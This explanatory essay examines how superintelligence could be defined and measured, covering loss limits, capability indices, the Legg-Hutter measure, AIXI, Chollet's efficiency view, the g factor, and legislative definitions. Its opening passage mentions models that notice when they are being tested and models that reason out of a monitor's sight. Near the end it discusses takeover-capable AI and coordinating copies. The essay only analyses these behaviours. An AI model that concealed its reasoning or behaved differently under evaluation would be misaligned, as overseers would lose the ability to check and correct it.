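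The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder on rewards. He thinks this may be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward teaches bad behaviour and intense training amplifies it. In Anthropic's automated audits, its four most recent models misbehaved less the stronger their pretraining was, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, since the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because models that have it can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

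Whichever route is safer, the third drawback is that a limit could make loss a less reliable measure of ability. OpenAI's table of losses and abilities describes labs that were free to improve both kinds of training. If a limit gave labs a reason to raise ability without lowering loss, the table would no longer hold, and a model with a loss of 0.80 could have abilities that previously required a loss of 0.70.

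### How a capability index works

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of what finished models can do. Anthropic adapted its index from one that Epoch AI maintains, and the method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses the problem that each benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a short time. Models of different ability all score 0% if the benchmark is too hard for them and 100% if it is too easy, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between.

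The solution uses item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. It assigns one number to each model, its capability, and two to each benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model gets about half marks, and its slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. Leaving aside marks gained by guessing, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

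score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 73% and one at 160 would score 88%. Models at 190 and 200 would both score above 99%, so this benchmark could hardly distinguish between them.

Researchers observe only the scores, so they use a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both, because those models' scores show which benchmark was harder. Ho and colleagues linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way.

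The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and warns that a score means nothing on its own. But when Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If Anthropic's version behaves similarly, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is about three doublings.

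However, Anthropic's version uses a different scale. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety evaluations. Too few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones to compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch AI's. Kaplan's case against loss therefore rests partly on tests that outsiders cannot rerun, although most people who have used both models would probably agree that o1 reasons better than GPT-4o.

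An index can only be as broad as its benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, and it needs results expressed as a number between 0 and 1, which favours tasks with answers that can be marked, such as mathematics and programming, over running a company or calming an angry crowd. Reinforcement learning also works best when answers can be marked, so an index may exaggerate how much it adds to general ability. A different mix of tests might narrow the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

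Developers can also raise a model's index score by training it for particular benchmarks, without improving its other abilities. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. Ho and colleagues also accept that describing a model's ability with one number is an oversimplification. A model can perform at the level of 160 on mathematics but score 155 overall, and a highly specialised system may score low despite being excellent in its field.

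### How much improvement loss leaves out

Kaplan's examples are pairs of models, and a sceptic could suspect him of choosing the most striking ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the general pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Because anyone can run these models, he could measure them all on the same text. He used nine datasets of web pages, code and other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for the different ways the models divide text into tokens.

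He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its log-perplexity before later training. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Between two models with equal perplexity, the one released a year later scores 6.9 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The 6.9-point gain is 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so these models would still have improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier if perplexity had stayed fixed.

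Ivanov got nearly the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures are misleading because they come from code, though he could not test OpenAI's models.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress if the finding carries over to the leading closed models, and he stresses that it may not. His sample starts after reasoning models arrived, so it leaves out the jump from GPT-4o to o1, which happened without a change in loss. Labs under a limit would also move people and compute into later stages of training, where progress might speed up.

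A limit could also do more than halve the pace. The formula adds the effects of pretraining and of everything else as if they were independent, but Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge and later training as what lets the model use it. If he is right, later training might run out of things to improve once pretraining stopped. Some of the 6.9 points may also come from developers training for the benchmarks. With 19 models and such a wide interval, the estimate is no more precise than "about half".

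The two measures also change differently over time. According to 机器之心, METR found that improvement in the capability index accelerated far less in 2026 than improvement in OpenAI's loss. Someone looking only at the loss curve would conclude that progress had become several times faster.

### Where superintelligence would fall on the two scales

Pachocki proposes loss as a basis for limits but does not claim that superintelligence begins at any particular value. Finding such a value would require measuring people's loss too, and people are poor at predicting tokens. Few programmers could assign accurate probabilities to a hundred thousand possible tokens, thousands of times in a row, in code they had never seen. Superhuman performance on this one task would also not establish superintelligence. GPT-3.5 could probably predict tokens better than people in 2022, but it plainly did not meet the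 standard of superiority to people in virtually all domains.

The test would also fail some minds that ought to pass. Vinge's human who thinks a million times faster than normal could outdo everyone at physics and negotiation and still be mediocre at predicting tokens. Bostrom's definition allows for a superintelligence made of cultured brain tissue, which might not assign probabilities to tokens at all.

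An index comes closer to the general definition, because it covers many tasks and ranks a system by how well it performs them. Adding people would also be fairly easy, since they could take the same benchmarks. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November 2026, well ahead of Fable 5.2 at 179.4. But neither Epoch AI's scale nor Anthropic's is anchored to human performance, so these scores don't measure how far either model is from the best human experts.

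Even if people were scored on the same scale, a high score would not show that a model outperforms them in virtually all domains. A model could score highly through extraordinary results in mathematics and programming while remaining below human level in a domain the benchmarks barely cover. Finding such a weakness requires separate results for each domain, which a single score does not provide.

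Epoch AI's index has no maximum in principle, but it cannot reliably score a model that gets nearly everything right on every benchmark. Measuring such a model requires harder tests. In mathematics, tests can keep getting harder well past human ability, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. For a peace treaty or a plan to reform a hospital, human judges would have to recognise an answer better than any they could have given themselves.

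## Superintelligence as general capability

Genewein and colleagues borrow a formal measure of general capability from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It is one of the most precise definitions available, and it covers every task a computer could set, whereas a capability index covers only the benchmarks its makers include.

### Adding up every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that it is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

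One of their examples is a guessing game. The agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing 1 is right only 18% of the time, while guessing 2 is right 81% of the time. Nobody tells the agent which coins it has, so it can do well with both kinds only by watching the results and adapting.

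The agent's intelligence is its expected reward in each possible environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
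- V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up over all the environments in E", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

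There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that favors simple explanations, as most people do here, will score higher.

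Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic learning program, which just records which action has led to the most reward after each observation, would score higher. The measure therefore excludes narrow systems without a separate rule.

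*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Even someone who thinks that simple explanations are more probable could doubt that simple tasks matter more. An environment whose description is 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) longer than another's gets about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight. Any single task that people care about, such as diagnosing an illness, would have almost no effect on the score.

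### AIXI, the upper limit

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives each a starting probability based on its weight. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation badly. Before each action, it considers all possible futures under all the hypotheses and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

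No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the complexity of every environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate any agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments. In theory, programs can come ever closer to AIXI as they get more compute, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for small improvements.

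AIXI has the best weighted average across environments, but it doesn't do best in every one. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be answering yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, intelligence means choosing the action most likely to succeed given the evidence, even though that action sometimes fails.

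A superintelligence would presumably score between people and AIXI, but nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do much better than some machine-learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. If so, a program that was excellent at millions of tiny abstract games but useless at law, physics and conversation could outscore every human without being a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

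Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by not applying the measure literally. They use it to show that intelligence can be a matter of degree with a known upper limit, and they define superintelligence by tasks of human interest. They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the whole procedure for training a model, not with a trained model. A specialised method may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows towards all computable tasks.

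### How the weights can change the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 1.0 in A and 0.2 in the others, and a generalist scores 0.6 in all three. The specialist's weighted total is 1/2 × 1.0 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.575, and the generalist's is 0.525.

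| Agent | Score in A, B, C | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The specialist wins with the original weights and loses badly when they are reversed, although neither agent has changed. The weights in turn depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with the rules of chess built in, "play chess" might take only a few bits, and Deep Blue would then get a high score. The measure therefore needs a reference machine, a particular idealised computer that runs the programs.

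The usual reply is that the choice of reference machine makes only a limited difference, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to an environment's complexity. That is a small addition when complexities run to millions of bits, but an environment's weight halves with each added bit, so a translator of only 100 bits could change the weight by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. They expected the effect to be small if the machine was simple and the agents were very capable.

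Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any agent, including AIXI, there is an environment that gives no reward ever again after the agent's first action and full reward forever after any other. On a reference machine where this environment has a very short program, it gets almost all the weight, so the agent scores close to 0 and agents that start with a different action score close to 1. They also proved the reverse, that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some reference machine.

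These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. A defender of the measure could allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt looked for a stable average over all machines, weighted by how easily they imitate one another, and failed because no such average exists. Another option is to require a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone must choose the standard machine. The proofs show that the formula doesn't determine the weights by itself, so whoever chooses the machine decides what counts as important. They don't show that sensible choices would lead to very different results in practice.

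### Learning and efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) objects to using skill as the measure of intelligence. He argues that a developer who knows the test in advance can give a system as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills, taking into account how far a new task differs from anything the system has met. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach expert level at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million. Their skill is equal, but Chollet would call the first one far more intelligent. He designed the ARC puzzles on this principle.

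Chollet also rejects the idea of a single absolute scale. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight, so a method can be good only for some range of problems. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by using unequal weights, but those weights depend on the reference machine. Chollet prefers to choose the range openly and picks the tasks that matter to people. On his account, a system could surpass human intelligence by learning more efficiently than people within that range or by learning efficiently over a wider one.

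Chollet's and Bostrom's definitions classify some systems differently. A model might outperform every expert in virtually every field after training on more text than a person could read in ten thousand lifetimes. Bostrom's definition is about performance, so the model would be superintelligent. Chollet's is about how efficiently a system learns, so the model's intelligence might be modest because it needed so much training to acquire its skill. A bright ten-year-old is the opposite case, since the child learns quickly but can't yet do much. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, includes the fair judgement that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but probably not the whole of it.

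Superintelligence is better defined by performance, because the word is meant to describe systems that could outdo people, however they acquired the ability. Chollet's point still matters to how a system could become superintelligent, because developers can train a system to be skilled only at tasks they know about and have data for. People also care about problems that nobody has faced, such as a new disease, and a system that learned slowly would handle those badly.

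Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed another account in two essays in 2008. He starts from optimisation power, which is how far a system can push events towards outcomes it prefers. He measures it by ranking all possible outcomes by preference and finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. Each halving of that fraction is one bit. If an engineer picks the fourth best of 1,024 possible bridge designs, only 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, are at least as good, so the engineer has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power.

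A program could find the best of 1,024 bridge designs, and so exert 10 bits of optimisation power, only by building and testing every one. Yudkowsky therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, which excludes Deep Blue because it only plays chess, and blind trial and error because it is inefficient.

Legg and Hutter consider such resource limits "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just for having a smaller brain. Their example shows why dividing by resources is a bad way to define superintelligence. A small model that used a hundredth of a large model's compute and did half as much would count as fifty times as intelligent, even if only the large model could outperform the best scientists.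 Efficiency is better treated as a separate property that affects how much ability a given amount of compute can produce. Yudkowsky's measure also depends on which outcomes are on the list and whose preferences rank them, so it still requires choices like those behind the Legg-Hutter weights.

### The argument that intelligence has no single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence. They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, on which intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and an agent can be very good at some and hopeless at others. A single score requires dividing them into types of task and deciding how much each type counts, and Chilson and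 Schwitzgebel argue that no way of doing so is uniquely correct. If one reasonable model put a system's intelligence at 3.56, another, about equally plausible, would give a very different number.

They conclude that the familiar sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence is misleading because it treats intelligence as a line along which machines advance. They would drop all three terms. They also observe that anyone who graphs exponentially growing intelligence has assumed that intelligence is a single quantity.

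The three-environment example supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view of the weights. Leike and Hutter's proofs do too, since even the most careful attempt to derive the weights from mathematics ended with an arbitrary choice. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale would throw away a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", and researchers can measure how strong those correlations are in practice.

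### What people's scores and models' scores have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a common factor explains this, and called it g, for general intelligence. Researchers estimate g by finding the weighted average of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. If five tests were unrelated, this average would account for about 20% of the variation. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), it typically accounts for 40% to 60% in people, and different sets of tests rank people in nearly the same order. Scores on g also help predict people's education and job performance.

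AI models show an even stronger common factor. Krakauer cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts it at 79.4% for recent leading models. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming, have a median correlation of 0.68, close to the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

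When scores correlate this closely, the choice of weights matters much less, because if every test ranks the models in almost the same order, almost any weighted average will too. This is a good answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel for comparisons among today's language models, and explains why capability indices work as well as they do.

A common factor is a poor basis for comparing models with people, because it describes differences within one group. Tall people tend to have long arms and legs, but that doesn't help anyone compare a person with an octopus. Language models have similar designs, learn from much of the same text and come from developers who try to improve everything at once. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after he removed the general tendency of later models to score higher. Progress over time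 therefore explains part of the common factor, but far from all of it.

The factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that its share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The last group had only four models, so this is weak evidence. He also found that once he removed the common factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. Much of this negative correlation is probably a result of the arithmetic. When the common part is subtracted from five scores, the remainders must roughly cancel out, which by itself makes their average correlation about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

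Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of separate abilities in *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 open-weight models. They compared six theories of how scores on six benchmarks relate to one another. The theory that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability fitted worst. The one they adopted combines a general ability with a further ability specific to each benchmark, and predicted held-back answers slightly better than a general ability alone. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly finds one dominant dimension and a smaller one, which it names after Anthropic's Claude models.

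Any such result also depends on the tests. Two studies from 2023 disagreed about whether language models have three main abilities or one, and *ADELE technical blog* attributes this partly to tests that aren't diverse enough. Chollet makes the same point with an analogy. People who run fast also tend to swim and jump well, so a set of sports tests would reveal a general factor of physical fitness, but this wouldn't show that a fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest, and they can hardly solve four-dimensional packing puzzles. Psychologists don't notice these limits because intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do.

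The common factor, g, is real and useful among similar systems, but it isn't a neutral scale for comparing people with machines. Defining superintelligence as a high score on g would repeat the problem with indices, and a machine might reach that score with a very different pattern of abilities from a person's.

### Dominance without a scale

Two agents can be compared without a scale if one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. For example, an all-rounder that scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 in environments A, B and C dominates both the specialist and the generalist. It matches the specialist in A and beats it in B and C, and it beats the generalist in all three. Its total is 0.8375 with the original weights and 0.8 with the weights reversed, well ahead of the others in both cases.

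The all-rounder would also win with any other positive weights. Each total is the sum of an agent's task scores, each multiplied by that task's weight, so an agent that scores at least as high as another on every task, and higher on at least one, must have the higher total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's two rival models would therefore both rank the all-rounder higher, however much their numbers differed. A system that beat people in every domain would be more capable than people on any reasonable measure, even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions and there is no correct way to combine them.

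*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an informal version of this reply. It concedes that intelligence is not a single quantity but points out that humans still far surpass chimpanzees, and it says a similar gap could open up between AI and humans.

This reply has a limit, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other if the tasks include every computable environment. If two agents would act differently at some point, some environment leads both of them to that point, then gives full reward forever for the first agent's action and none for the second's. Another environment does the opposite. Even AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing, because in some environments doing nothing is the best policy.

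Dominance is therefore possible only over a restricted range of tasks. Bostrom's definition includes such a restriction, "domains of interest", and would be impossible to satisfy without it. Somebody still has to choose those domains, but that is easier than deciding how much each one matters, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel say nobody can do without being arbitrary. People who disagree about whether medicine matters more than law can agree that both belong on the list.

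Dominance also supports fewer conclusions than a scale would. It doesn't rank the specialist against the generalist, since each is better at some tasks. It also can't show that one system is twice as intelligent as another, or that intelligence is growing exponentially. Someone using it can say that a machine has overtaken people but needs another measure to say how quickly the machine is improving.

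### What "virtually all" leaves open

Bostrom requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, and full dominance would probably be too strict. He notes that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do. People therefore don't dominate bats, although few would hesitate to call people more intelligent. But a single exception, such as the all-rounder scoring only 0.1 in environment C, makes the weights matter again.

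| Agent | Score in A, B, C | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8375 | 0.8 |
| All-rounder with a gap | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7375 | 0.4 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The agent with a gap beats the generalist under the first weights and loses under the second. If A and B share the rest of the weight equally, the agent with a gap stays ahead as long as C has less than about 41% of the total. When there are hundreds of domains and one exception, hardly anyone would give the exception that much weight. "Virtually all" can therefore reasonably be read to mean that the system comes out ahead under every set of weights that somebody could seriously defend. People can use this reading without agreeing on the correct weights, as long as they agree on which weights are absurd.

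The number of exceptions also depends on how finely someone divides the domains, as the different descriptions of AlphaFold showed. With many narrow domains, people will almost certainly be better at something. A broad domain such as medicine hides these exceptions, because somebody has to combine speed, accuracy and bedside manner into a single score.

The word "greatly" causes a similar difficulty. An agent that scored 0.61 on every task would dominate the generalist, but nobody would say it greatly exceeded the generalist. To judge whether a lead is large, researchers need a meaningful scale within each domain, even if they never combine the domains. Some tasks have such a scale (in chess, how often one player beats another), but it is unclear what being ten times better at philosophy would mean.

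Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a general superintelligence is likely. They expect people to keep some strengths that machines lack as long as AI systems and brains have different designs. This prediction about which systems will exist doesn't make the concept incoherent. Whether they are right also depends on which strengths people keep. A system that was worse than people only at judging wine would still be superintelligent on most readings of "virtually all". A lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is more serious. Genewein and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of current models. Doctors, engineers and diplomats all depend on continual learning, so a system without it would do worse in each of their fields once the work lasted long enough.

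## Smarter than whom: the human standard in the definition

The all-rounder and the generalist are easy to compare because each has one score on every task. Humans as a group have no single score, because people differ enormously in how well they do the same task. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concludes that there is no single "human level" for a machine to reach. A definition of superintelligence therefore has to specify whose performance counts.

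### From a typical person to all of humanity

The lowest standard in use is a typical person. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls a general-purpose system "human-competitive" if it performs at about the average human level. His examples are OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024.

A higher standard is the best expert in each field. Aguirre's "full" AGI does essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as top experts, which is a much stronger notion than AI at the level of a typical person. Bostrom's 1998 definition goes further, requiring a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best brains in practically every field. Even a machine that only matched the best expert in each field would have a combination of abilities that no person has, since nobody is the best physicist, lawyer and novelist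 at once. Aguirre suggests imagining the ten most capable people one knows of as a single person who also speaks 100 languages and never tires.

Some tasks, such as designing an airliner, are beyond any expert working alone. A machine that designed a mediocre airliner would outperform every individual engineer but not an aircraft manufacturer, which is a reason to compare machines with large organisations. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This description compares AI with experts on quality and with a corporation on quantity. A million copies of a competent accountant could do as much work as a corporation without being able to design its products.

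The highest standard is humanity as a whole. Aguirre reserves "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise. His minimum is a large number of AIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, think 100 times as fast and coordinate extremely well. He allows the advantage to lie in generality, quality, speed or something else, so a much faster system might qualify even if it were no wiser than humanity's experts.

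These standards can't be strictly ranked from lowest to highest, because a group isn't better than its best member at everything. A committee of a thousand novelists would probably write a worse novel than one of them working alone. Humanity has also never worked together on a single problem, so nobody knows how well it would do.

### Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues solve the committee problem in a footnote by letting the human group use whatever team size suits the task. It could give a novel to its best writer and an airliner to thousands of engineers. To count as artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system has to exceed the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve this way. This standard is higher than the top level of an earlier scale, Levels of AGI, which compares a system with individual experts.

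Genewein and colleagues also quantify the standard, requiring an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010. The ASI should also take no more than a tenth of the time. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 years of expert work, and the ASI would have about one year to do better. The system must do this on virtually all tasks, but it can consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

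The definition includes a date because better tools and education make people more capable, so a standard of "what people can do" rises over time. Without a date, people could in principle match any ASI by first building one and then asking it for the answer, so nothing would ever count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues judge that their group of experts could not have built an ASI in ten years starting from 2010. They are probably right, since the worldwide AI industry has not built a system that meets their definition in the sixteen years since then.

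Fixing the date also settles which tools the people may use. They keep their calculators, search engines, supercomputers and chess programs, so a machine doesn't qualify just by being good at arithmetic. But the standard will become dated. By 2040, a system could easily beat the 2010 experts and still add little to what people could do with the tools of 2040. The standard could still be useful, as horsepower still is to engineers.

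Nobody can run the test as described, because it would mean hiring tens of thousands of experts and erasing what they have learned since 2010. The nearest substitute is a problem that a field worked on for a long time without modern AI. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. AI proved it in November 2026, and *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof has thrown the mathematical world into disarray. AI did better on this task than the whole field had in more than 160 years, although the field never put tens of thousands of coordinated people on it. An ASI would need similar results in medicine, engineering, diplomacy and nearly everything else.

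Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which has no date. Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. An AI that designs better drugs than any pharmaceutical company would not qualify if its designs improved by 5% when chemists reviewed them.

They rejected this definition partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher if people can use AI to keep increasing their own abilities. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete once they could add no more thinking to a system's work. Someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. Researchers could test the rejected definition by running a system with and without human helpers, so it might still be useful as a measurement.

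### Overwhelming superintelligence

Some writers on AI risk are mainly concerned with a stronger kind of system that could out-plan humanity as a whole. They call it "overwhelming superintelligence" because they think the plain word is losing its meaning. People increasingly apply it to models that are superhuman at some programming tasks but lose focus on long ones. In September 2026, The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) reported that President Trump had announced at the United Nations that AI would be renamed "superintelligence". The writers who prefer the new term would rather use a clumsy name that nobody else wants for a precise concept than argue over the meaning of a short, popular one. They also want a way to talk about "moderate" superintelligences, which would be smarter than any individual but might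 still be controllable by people.

Opponents reply that Bostrom already defined "superintelligence" and that today's models don't meet his definition. They argue that until recently hardly anyone used the word for a machine that beats most people at certain tasks. They welcome new terms for real distinctions but object to giving up a good word whenever advertisers misuse it. They concede that specialists who insist on their own meanings can become hard for outsiders to follow.

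Those who object to calling every impressive model superintelligent have the better argument. But Bostrom's definition doesn't distinguish a machine smarter than any one person from one smarter than everyone together, and the difference matters a great deal for safety. People who keep the word "superintelligence" still need another term for a machine smarter than everyone together.

"Overwhelming" may be the wrong term, because the power to overwhelm depends on the world as well as on the AI. An AI that can break into any power station running old software could hold a country to ransom, but it would only be a nuisance if the operators had updated their systems and kept manual controls. The AI is equally intelligent in both cases. Some critics therefore prefer to call a dangerous system "takeover-capable" and to keep a separate name for a mind so far beyond people that no defence would work.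 One of them points out that individual people have conquered large parts of the world while being smarter than their rivals in only a few ways.

Supporters of the term count this dependence on the world as an advantage. They want to prevent any unfriendly AI from being able to overwhelm everyone, and people can do that either by not building such a capable system or by making society harder to attack. This is a sensible way to think about danger but a bad way to define intelligence, because an unchanged AI would become less superintelligent whenever other people installed security updates.

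Comparing a superintelligence with humanity requires considering how well each side can coordinate. A thousand copies of a moderate superintelligence may be harmless if each pursues its own assignment, but they behave more like one much stronger system if they can work together. Likewise, the relevant human opponent is the part of humanity that can organise a response in time.

### Definitions in a contract, a statement and two bills

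A definition must be precise to be enforceable, and one way to make it precise is to avoid comparing AI with humans. Aguirre mentions leaked documents that reportedly show OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. An accountant could check this, but a very popular narrow product might meet the definition.

Campaigners and legislators still define superintelligence by comparison with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute released the statement on October 22, 2025, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and it now has more than 71,000 signatures. The institute's press release, *Prominent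 Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely than the statement does.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives their definition of superintelligence.

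| Text | Compared with | Margin | Range | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans" | Significantly better | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Institute's press release | "All humans" | Better | Most cognitive tasks | None |
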